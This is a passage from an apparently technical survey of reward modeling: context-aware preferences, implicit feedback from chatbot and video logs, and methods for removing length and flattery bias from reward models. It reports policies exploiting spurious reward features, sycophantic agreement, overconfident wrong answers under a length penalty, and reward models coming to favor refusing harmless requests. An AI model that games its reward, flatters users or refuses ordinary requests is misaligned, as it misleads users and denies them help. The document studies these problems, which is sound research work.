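For that, the reward model needs to know something about the user or the purpose. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, published in 2024, divide the task into finding the context and judging the answers given that context. They show that

total error ≤ error when given the right context + change in the prediction from using the wrong one

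To test the judging step, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples. Each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which answer is preferred. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. Because each answer is preferred in exactly one context, the design guarantees a form of overlap, and a model that ignores the context can't do better than chance.

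| Reward model | No context | Short criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training on these data | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral 7B, after training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2%, 50.0% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The examples were deliberately clear-cut, so these figures are what is possible when the context determines the answer. On another dataset, which was not built around reversals, the trained model reached 79 percent.

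Pitis and colleagues also found that models sometimes ignore the context. They added an instruction that answers should be nonsense and ratings random, which should have lowered agreement with the usual preferences to 50 percent. On one dataset, the Mistral model still matched those preferences 81 percent of the time before training on the reversals and 54 percent afterward.

Predictions of real users' choices were harder to improve. For 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the answers. Adding this context raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. Accuracy reached 90.9 percent when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, but the context could then reveal that choice. The remaining difficulty seems to be finding the right context.

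A user's earlier choices may help a reward model predict later ones. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo make choices for each, and then asked it to reconstruct the profiles from some of those choices. Their trained reward model predicted 53 percent of new choices correctly without a profile, 76 percent with a profile reconstructed from 32 choices, and 80 percent with the true profile. Real users may be less consistent than the five invented ones.

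Irrelevant context can also make reward models less accurate. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models profiles with about 200 statements of a user's values and four of their style preferences. The best model chose the right answer about 75 percent of the time, compared with over 99 percent when the profile contained only the relevant information. The researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from the relevant information, which helps explain the 99 percent. When values and style conflicted, the models tended to follow style.

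### Do the models learn from past choices or past questions?

A user's history contains both the questions they asked and the answers they chose. If users with different aims ask different questions, a reward model can guess the type of user from the questions and ignore the choices. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in reward models that take a user's past comparisons as input. They swapped the labels in those comparisons so that every rejected answer became the chosen one, which made the history represent a user with the opposite taste.

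On average, 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did make some use of the history, however. On one dataset, including it raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 percent, but accuracy on new data was only 53 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts such as which questions the user had asked before.

Their remedy uses each past comparison to adjust a small part of the network's weights, W, for that user:

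new W = old W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that summarize the chosen and rejected answers, each together with the prompt. The list v represents a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the step size. The update raises the scores of answers that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. The formula subtracts one summary from the other, so anything they share cancels, including whatever the prompt contributes equally to both. The road cancelled in the same way when both driving clips came from one highway.

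Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, and this now changed 78 percent of the correct predictions. The rest can stay the same because the model's starting preference may outweigh the update. On the dataset mentioned above, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 53 to 75 percent, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier method. On two other datasets, the new method reached only 64 and 61 percent.

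These results come from small language models and simulated users, whose tastes are based on quality scores or mixtures of existing reward models. They don't show how well the method would work for people who write their own prompts. However, the label swap requires no new data, so a company could run it on the histories it already has.

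## Feedback logged while people use chatbots and video apps

Most people who use a chatbot never compare two answers or rate one. They copy a paragraph, complain in their next message, or close the window. Companies can log these unrequested reactions, called implicit feedback, at almost no cost. But a user who leaves without reacting may be satisfied or may have given up. Some kinds of answers also draw more reactions than others, regardless of quality. For example, people often paste a useful fact into a document but rarely copy a friendly reply.

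Attempts to learn from such reactions have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They trained models on the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether it was positive or negative. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

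### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on WildChat without annotated pairs. They first had a language model classify the user's next message after each of 10,000 answers. About 82 percent of these messages expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. The count leaves out users who never wrote again.

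Because praise was so rare, the researchers used a finer scale:

- 1: the user rejects the answer
- 2: the user corrects an error
- 3: the user engages with the answer, for example by asking a relevant follow-up question
- 4: the user expresses satisfaction

Unclear cases went into a neutral category. The researchers then relabeled about 12,310 of them as positive because the user had reacted positively to a similar message within two turns. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had about 186,000 examples.

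The levels have an order, but the distance between them is unknown. WildReward therefore uses ordinal regression, which turns each label y into three yes-or-no questions: is y above 1, above 2, above 3? The model estimates a probability for each and pays the usual logarithmic penalty when it is wrong. The score of an answer is

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6.

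The table compares WildReward with three reward models trained on preference pairs. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | 84.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
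| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on factual correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model resists irrelevant differences in style. It did worse than the strongest models on the other three tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because WildReward starts from Qwen3, while most of the other models start from older ones such as Llama 3.

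Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B. The model generated eight answers to each prompt and learned from the ones WildReward scored highest and lowest. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM instead.

### What the filtering leaves in

Dropping neutral cases keeps the model from treating silence as dislike. The 572 corrections address another effect of context: people who make sensitive requests complain about correct refusals. The corrections make up only 0.3 percent of the data, but with them the 4B version of WildReward preferred a justified refusal in 90.4 percent of test pairs, compared with 28.5 percent without them. It also became worse at recognizing unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer in 72 percent of pairs, down from 97 percent.

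None of these steps adjusts for the kind of prompt or for how readily people react to it. Suppose users like 60 of every 100 answers about code and 60 of every 100 stories, and react positively to a tenth of the ones they like. They complain about half of the code answers they dislike, because the code doesn't run, but about only a tenth of the stories they dislike. The log then contains 6 positive and 20 negative reactions to code, and 6 positive and 4 negative reactions to stories. Once the neutral cases are removed, 23 percent of the code answers are counted as good, compared with 60 percent of the stories.

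WildReward labels each answer separately, so it lacks the partial protection of comparing two answers to the same prompt. A fixed penalty for coding prompts would do harm if a company rejected every answer below a certain score, a use the researchers have in mind. The model might also learn to associate the complaints with something common in coding answers, such as numbered steps, and then penalize it in answers to other prompts.

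Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 WildChat answers held out of training. WildReward separated answers with positive reactions from those with negative ones much better than the models trained on pairs did. But a model that had only learned which prompts draw complaints would also do well on this test. Repeating the test within groups of similar prompts would show how much of WildReward's advantage comes from judging the answers.

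Models trained on the same amount of data from ten times as many users also performed better. Having more users reduces the effect of each person's habits, but not of habits that most users share, such as complaining when code fails.

### Equally good answers, copied at different rates

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose to model the tendency to react as well as the preference. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. This sorts answers into four groups:

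| Group | User likes the answer | User is inclined to act | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no |

Suppose a log contains 1,000 answers to factual questions and 1,000 replies in casual conversation. Users like 600 of each. They copy 80 percent of the factual answers they like, but only 10 percent of the conversational replies they like, so the log contains 480 copied factual answers and 60 copied conversational replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as disliked will score the factual answers eight times as high, although users like both kinds equally often.

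If the company knew the copying rates, it could use inverse propensity weighting, which here means dividing the number of copies by the probability that a user who liked the answer would copy it. The estimates would then be 480 / 0.8 = 600 for factual answers and 60 / 0.1 = 600 for conversational replies. Weighting produces noisier estimates where copies are rare. By chance alone, the estimate for factual answers would typically be off by about 20, and the one for conversational replies by about 75. If nobody copied conversational replies, overlap would fail and weighting could not help.

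ImplicitRM tries to learn the copying rates from the log. One network estimates p, the probability that the user likes an answer, and another estimates t, the probability that they are inclined to act. Leaving out a small constant that the researchers add for stability, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator of w is the probability of the positive and passive group, and the denominator is the probability of no copy. With the correct values, w is 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23 for factual answers and 0.54 / 0.94 = 0.57 for conversational replies. This adds 120 liked answers to the 480 copied factual answers and 540 liked replies to the 60 copied conversational replies, so both totals are again 600.

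For copied answers, w is 1. The corrected training penalty is

−w · ln(p) − (1 − w) · ln(1 − p)

The network for t has a matching penalty, weighted by the probability that the user was inclined to act. Training repeatedly computes the weights, holds them fixed, and updates both networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that this penalty equals, on average, the penalty computed from everyone's true preferences, provided that the estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log determines only the product of p and t. A copying rate of 48 percent fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.8 just as well as p = 0.8 and t = 0.6. The formulas also treat p and t symmetrically, so if both started training at 0.5, they would stay equal and settle at the square root of the copying rate. Factual answers would then still look much better than conversational replies, at 0.69 compared with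 0.24.

Real networks start from random values and generalize across similar answers, but neither property reveals which answers people would copy if they liked them. A company could find out by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer and checking how many of those who did had copied it.

### Results with simulated reactions

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with existing quality or safety ratings. They divided the answers into liked and disliked, simulated the reactions, and measured how well each model recovered the original labels. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means the model did no better than always predicting the average.

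| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers count as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM without learning t | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.926 for safety when trained using ImplicitRM and 0.838 using the simplest method.

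However, the simulated reactions depended on whether the answer was truly good and on which positive reactions were randomly hidden, not on the kind of prompt. The experiment therefore shows that ImplicitRM handles missing positives, but it doesn't test the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that motivates the paper. If users copy the same share of liked answers for every kind of prompt, the simplest method produces scores that are too low but in the right order on average. The measure in the table penalizes those low scores even when the order is right.

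### Which chatbot wrote the answer, and how the users joined

A log may also combine answers from several chatbots and feedback from users who joined in different ways. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines what reward models learn from such differences, using two datasets in which recruited participants wrote prompts and judged the answers. PRISM has about 1,400 users, 21 chatbots and 57,900 pairs of answers. The part of Community Alignment used in the paper has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, all from one chatbot. The participants gave their opinions on request, so missing feedback was not a problem.

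The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each user's pairs were in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. For every pair, they calculated

memorization = average P(correct choice) when trained on the pair − average P(correct choice) when not

They then trained a small network to predict memorization from features of the answers and users, and estimated how much each group of features contributed to its predictions.

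In PRISM, the identity of the chatbots was the strongest predictor, with an average contribution of 0.45, followed by the gap between the user's ratings of the two answers, with 0.25. In Community Alignment, that gap was the strongest predictor, with 0.47, followed by characteristics of the user, with 0.19.

The reward models received no chatbot names, so they must have recognized the chatbots from their writing. Recognizing the chatbot is often useful, because users prefer some chatbots to others, and the reward models ranked them in much the same order. But the reward models did much worse on new pairs in which a generally popular chatbot wrote the worse answer. In the training pairs, they had memorized many of these exceptions. They also did worse when both answers came from the same chatbot, which is a concern for policy training because a reward model there usually compares answers from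 a single chatbot.

In Community Alignment, the effect of user characteristics came mainly from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ in English proficiency or choice of topics, but that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They conclude that the reward models had memorized a trace of how the dataset was built. This is hard to separate from an effect of education, because the second wave consisted almost entirely of less educated users, and only about 2 percent of all users were less educated people from the first wave.

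These results are associations, and the reward models had only 1 billion parameters. A less extensive test on PRISM, using 3-billion-parameter reward models, gave similar results. The researchers recommend testing reward models on chatbots and groups of users that are not in the training data to expose this kind of shortcut.

### Watch time and video length

Video apps record how long each person watches, so they have a reaction to almost every item. But watch time also depends on the length of the video. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) studies this on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. In the paper's causal diagram, a video's length affects both how long people watch it and whether the app shows it. An app that tries to maximize watch time shows more long videos, which then dominate the data for the next model.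 Over 11 months, Kuaishou's recommendations shifted toward longer videos.

Their method compares watch times among videos of similar length:

1. Sort all views by video length and divide them into equal groups.
2. Replace each watch time with its percentile within its group.
3. Train one model to predict this percentile for any user and video.
4. Convert the prediction back into a watch time, using the distribution for that group.

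Suppose someone watches 20 seconds of a 25-second video and 60 seconds of a five-minute one. If those times are at the 80th and 40th percentiles of their groups, the percentiles suggest more interest in the short video. Step 4 converts them back into 20 and 60 seconds, so the long video still ranks first. The researchers intended this, because the app's goal was to maximize watch time and they regard the direct effect of length on it as legitimate. A developer who wanted to measure interest would have to stop after step 3.

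A model that predicted watch time directly put 63.8 percent of pairs of videos for the same user in the right order, on a weighted average over users. Predicting percentiles instead, with all videos in one group, raised this to 65.6 percent, and dividing the videos into 30 groups by length raised it to 66.6 percent. More than half the gain came from using percentiles, before any adjustment for length.

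With 100 groups, accuracy fell to 66.1 percent. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop to smaller groups making the estimated distributions less reliable. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since each group still contained about 12 million views.

In a live test, a refined version of the method increased total watch time by 0.746 percent compared with direct prediction. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test doesn't show that people enjoyed the videos more.

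### Comparing viewers, and separating habit from enjoyment

Length is only one reason some videos get watched longer. The ByteDance paper *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes two percentiles for each watch time, one relative to everyone who saw the same video and one relative to the same user's views of videos of similar length. It then combines the two into one score.

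Comparing a user with other viewers of the same video removes the effects of the video's length, popularity and creator, but it also removes the effect of its quality. If almost everyone finishes one video and almost everyone abandons another, the average percentile is about 50 for both. The percentiles show who liked a video more than other viewers did, but not which video is better. Comparing the video with the user's own history restores some of that information, since a good video will usually rank high among the videos a person has watched.

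In a live test, the combined score increased watch time by 0.32 percent and reduced skipping by 0.86 percent. On public data from Kuaishou, it also predicted the order of watch times slightly better than Zhan and colleagues' method (67.3 percent versus 65.5 percent with the simplest network).

YouTube's approach combines watch time with other reactions. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, point out that dividing watch time by length just reverses the bias, because short videos are easier to finish. Their model, which runs on YouTube Shorts, splits the prediction for each reaction into two parts:

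log-odds of the reaction = baseline + remainder

The baseline depends only on the video's length, the viewing session and the user's general tendency to react. It trains separately, so the remainder learns mainly what the baseline can't explain. The model ignores missing reactions, such as a missing survey answer, instead of counting them as negative.

The rest depends on three numbers, for watching, readiness to respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The app ranks videos by the first and third. It leaves out readiness to respond because a video that gets many reactions may be getting dislikes.

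The baseline can also capture real preferences. If people enjoy short videos more, the baseline will learn that preference from video length, and the ranking score will tend to leave it out. The percentile labels for driving had a similar problem, because they relied on the assumption that every type of road had the same share of aggressive drivers.

The new model was better than YouTube's previous one at predicting likes, but worse at predicting which videos people would finish. Its score for predicting finishes was 0.018 lower overall. When Chang and colleagues divided the videos by length, the score was only 0.005 lower on average for videos under a minute and 0.003 higher for longer ones. We would expect this pattern if the previous model had gained accuracy by predicting that people finish short videos.

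In a 14-day live test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent. This measure is closer to what viewers want than watch time is, but the researchers don't explain how YouTube calculates it. If it relies on likes or watch time, it may share their biases.

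## Reward models that favor long or flattering answers

Answer length can mislead a chatbot's reward model much as video length misleads a recommendation system. Researchers have studied length and agreement with the user more than any other spurious features in rewards for language models. Unlike road type or sea ice, these features are properties of the behavior itself. Two answers to the same prompt can differ in length, so comparing answers within a prompt doesn't remove the effect of length.

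### How length and flattery enter the data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite a count across public preference datasets in *Patterning in Practice*, in which the longer of two answers won 56 to 63 percent of the time. Optimization can magnify such an imbalance, as it did with the one undeserved point in the first section. A 60 percent win rate amounts to a bonus of 0.41 points, which at τ = 0.1 raises the share of long answers from 50 to 98 percent.

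Some of the preference for length is justified. People like thorough answers, which tend to be longer, so thoroughness is a confounder that links length to choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words add information. It also describes two attempts to remove the influence of length, one by balancing the training data and one by giving length a separate score. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

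Researchers call flattery and undue agreement "sycophancy". In the studies that Lamparth and colleagues review, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. In chatbot logs, the person judging an answer is often the one whose opinion it endorses. Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, but a reward model can only distinguish that case from sycophancy if it can detect factual errors.

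A reward model can favor long answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used a dataset in which preferred answers averaged 623 tokens (word fragments) and rejected ones 707, counting their prompts. On a separate benchmark, a standard reward model trained on this data still tended to give longer answers higher scores (correlation 0.53). A few very long rejected answers may have raised the rejected average, or the underlying language model may have already had the bias before this training.

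### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the reward model's representation of a prompt and answer, h, into two parts. One part, z, should contain the causes of people's preferences, and the other, u, should contain everything else, such as length. Only z affects the reward. The training objective is

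minimize: L_pref + λ₁ · K(z) + λ₂ · L_rec + λ₃ · K(u) − λ₄ · L_adv

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The K terms limit how much information each part carries, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts. L_adv is the loss of an adversary trained to predict people's choices from u, and the minus sign again favors features that make the adversary fail.

This objective does not distinguish a true cause of choices from a spurious feature that also predicts them. If longer answers win more often in the training data, encoding length in z reduces L_pref, and the adversary pushes length out of u. Both pressures move length into z, which determines the reward.

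CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in a dialogue training set. In the test data, the phrase was equally likely in both. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM, compared with training and testing on clean data. It fell by 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, so most of the protection may come from the limit. It is unclear why the limit would discard this phrase, since ranking the training pairs by the phrase alone would get 80 percent of them right, while the models reached only 71 to 72 percent on clean dialogue data.

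On math problems, the competing reward models gave longer solutions lower scores, so length bias can favor short answers as well as long ones. CausalRM's scores barely changed with length. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 percent of problems from the training benchmarks, compared with 67.8 percent for those trained with a standard reward model and 72.5 percent for those trained with the best competing method. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answer in 55 percent of comparisons and the standard policy's answer in 12 percent.

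Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove when such a split is possible. Their method, CARD, requires someone to name a measurable spurious feature S, such as length. It defines the useful part of the representation, C, as the largest set of hidden factors that are statistically independent of S. A model that fits the data can recover C, up to a reversible transformation, if the remaining factors vary enough with S. CARD first trains an encoder by minimizing

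reconstruction error + β · KL(q(Z | text) ‖ p(Z | S)) + λ · HSIC(C, S)

Z stands for all the hidden factors, including C. The middle term keeps the factors inferred from a text close to those the model predicts for that value of S. HSIC measures linear and nonlinear dependence between C and S, and is zero when they are independent. A reward model then learns from C alone.

In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly with correct answers in the training data, and the researchers varied how often it did so in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary reward model. In another test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. After this link changed, CARD's lowest accuracy was 60 percent and the ordinary model's was 31 percent. These experiments used small, older language models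 and did not train a policy on the rewards.

CARD requires the useful part, C, to be independent of length. If thorough answers tend to be longer, C therefore leaves out thoroughness. The guarantee covers removing length, but not preserving what makes a longer answer better.

A second theorem compares labelers to cover the case where nobody can name the spurious feature. Suppose one labeler responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. The theorem gives conditions for recovering the factors they share, accuracy and clarity. But every labeler must care about every legitimate factor, and no spurious factor may influence them all. If all the labelers like long answers, the method treats length as legitimate. Ng and colleagues tested only the version in which the spurious feature is named.

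### Removing information about a named bias

The method that Li and colleagues propose, DIR, doesn't divide the representation. It penalizes the whole representation for revealing a named bias, b, such as which of two answers is longer. The ideal objective is

maximize: I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ · I(prediction; b)

I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. It is hard to calculate, so a small classifier q tries to guess b from H, the difference between the model's representations of the two answers. The reward model minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the average, over pairs i, of

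ln q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average over j of ln q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)

The first term measures how well the classifier's prediction fits the pair's own label, and the second measures how well it fits the labels of all pairs in the batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the right one a probability of 90 percent, the difference between the terms is 1.1. If it can only give each label a probability of 50 percent, the difference is zero. The classifier keeps retraining so that it can still detect the information if the reward model starts to encode it differently.

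DIR worked best on formatting. The researchers added training pairs that labeled a bold version of an answer as better than an identical plain one. These pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, but a standard reward model preferred bold text 89 percent of the time. With DIR, the figure was 51 percent, close to the ideal of 50. To test sycophancy, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40 percent of the training examples, usually in the preferred answer. On test pairs where the rejected answer contained the phrase, DIR raised accuracy from 82.6 to 88.6 percent.

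The correlation between length and reward fell less, from 0.53 to 0.47. Policies trained with DIR still gave shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline. They also averaged 66.2 percent on nine benchmarks, while the best competing method averaged 63.9 percent.

### Changing the training data

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed in 2026, adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. As *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the construction, a known transformation changes the spurious features of a preferred answer while leaving its substance roughly intact. For length, this could be a rewrite that adds words but no content. Each version counts as the winner equally often. If d is the difference between their scores, the average Bradley–Terry penalty is

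−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by one point. A tie between two versions that already score equally has no effect on training. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore looks for the ties that would most reduce reliance on the spurious feature, within a fixed budget.

The weakness of this method is that the added words can make an answer tedious. The two versions then aren't equally good, and treating them as tied trains the reward model to ignore a fault that readers mind.

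Wang and colleagues keep the original pairs but change how much each one counts. They start from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting). The correct answer has the richer style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in normal ones, and the plainer style in hard ones. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds of comparison.

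To find out which training pairs cause the bias, the researchers sample many slightly different versions of the trained model's weights. They then calculate, for each training pair,

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on this pair − average training loss)

If the benchmark loss and the loss on a pair tend to rise and fall together, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers solve for weights that should make the model better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, then retrain it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

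| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted, one target per difficulty | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Reweighted, separate targets for each subject area | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |

The first reweighting cut the gap between easy and hard comparisons from 45 points to 17 but did not improve overall accuracy. The second raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points on RM-Bench but lowered it by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 result is more independent, because RM-Bench supplied the targets as well as the scores.

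As a side effect, the first reweighting also lowered accuracy on easy comparisons by 44 points for requests about sensitive topics that deserve an answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The reweighting reduced the influence of these pairs because they favored length, but those pairs also taught the model not to refuse harmless requests.

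### Editing a finished reward model

Some methods change a reward model's internal activity when it scores an answer, without retraining the model. SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates this activity into features. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 10.3 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 5.5. Their second reweighting changed accuracy by almost the same amounts, though on a different reward model.

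Fein and colleagues (2026) remove a single direction from the representation. To find it, they average the representations of long answers and of short answers to the same prompts, and take the difference between the two averages. They then subtract the part of each representation that lies along this direction, with the same kind of projection that ReCouPLe uses to set apart a stated reason.

Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom helped develop this method, tested it on five reward models. Each model selected the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the edit. In length-adjusted comparisons, the answers selected with the edit won 51.5 to 54.4 percent of the time for four of the models and 46.2 percent for the fifth.

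They also tested a method that fits a curve to reward and length, then subtracts the reward the curve predicts. Across all answers to all prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. This same-prompt correlation was now negative in four of the five models, so longer answers to a prompt tended to score lower.

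An invented example shows how this can happen. One prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1.0 and 1.1. Another has answers of 500 and 600 words that score 3.0 and 3.1. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.48 per 100 words, mostly because the second prompt's answers score higher. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.38 points behind the shorter one, although it had been 0.1 ahead. The correlation between length and score within each prompt is what matters, because a policy chooses among answers to one prompt at a time.

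### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

The main objection to all these methods is that spurious features tend to be correlated, so when a correction stops one from raising the reward, optimization may exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

To demonstrate this, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

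At each step, the policy wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from their relative scores. The researchers trained it four times at each of three penalty levels and tested it on new questions.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
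| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But the policy gave more wrong answers to open-ended questions and stated more confidence in them. Training without the penalty barely changed either figure, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already favor confident answers.

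The experiment gives better evidence of hidden harm than of a shift toward confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not check whether the policy exploited the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher more than it had before. Accuracy at the highest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

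A length penalty could also affect sycophancy. Eight language models wrote about 14,000 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's behavior were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Criticism may need more explanation than approval, so a length penalty could favor approval, although this experiment did not find that effect.

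Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained with and without it:

| | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the test set, the reward model and the correction stay the same, and only the initial language model varies. The test scores are therefore identical, but the trained policies include all four outcomes.

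They propose that developers use the original and corrected rewards to train policies, or at least to pick the best of many answers, and then compare true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers would repeat this with at least two different starting models. This test can rule out substitution only among the features measured. It also needs a good measure of quality, since the multiple-choice test alone would have missed the harm in their own experiment. The classification treats any change in another spurious feature as a side effect, even a welcome one such as less flattery.

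### Did anyone test the debiasing methods for this?

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, twelve showed better quality but did not track enough other features, and the outcome was undetermined in the other thirteen.

CARD, DIR and the reweighting method are all in the last group. Nobody trained a policy using CARD or reweighting, so there was nothing to compare. The rise in refusals after reweighting may be a case of substitution inside the reward model, or the correction may have removed something useful along with length. DIR has better evidence because Li and colleagues trained policies that scored higher on most benchmarks. One of these, TriviaQA, supplied the open-ended questions on which the length penalty did harm. But Lamparth and colleagues argue that the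 results don't show whether DIR removed bias or made the policies better at the tasks in general, and they found no measurements of other spurious features in the policies' answers.

The survey does not cover CausalRM or tie training. CausalRM's main results include the accuracy of trained policies on math problems, where a correct answer is hard to fake. Its dialogue results rely on an AI judge, which may itself favor confident or agreeable answers. Tie training equalizes scores only along the feature that the transformation changes, so it does not prevent a shift to a different feature.

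### From chatbot answers to driving logs

Anyone can count the words in an answer, and a language model can rewrite it at another length. With driving logs, engineers can often label the road type, but they can't turn a recorded highway drive into the same manner of driving on a residential street. Tie training would need a simulator, or drivers willing to repeat a maneuver on both types of road.

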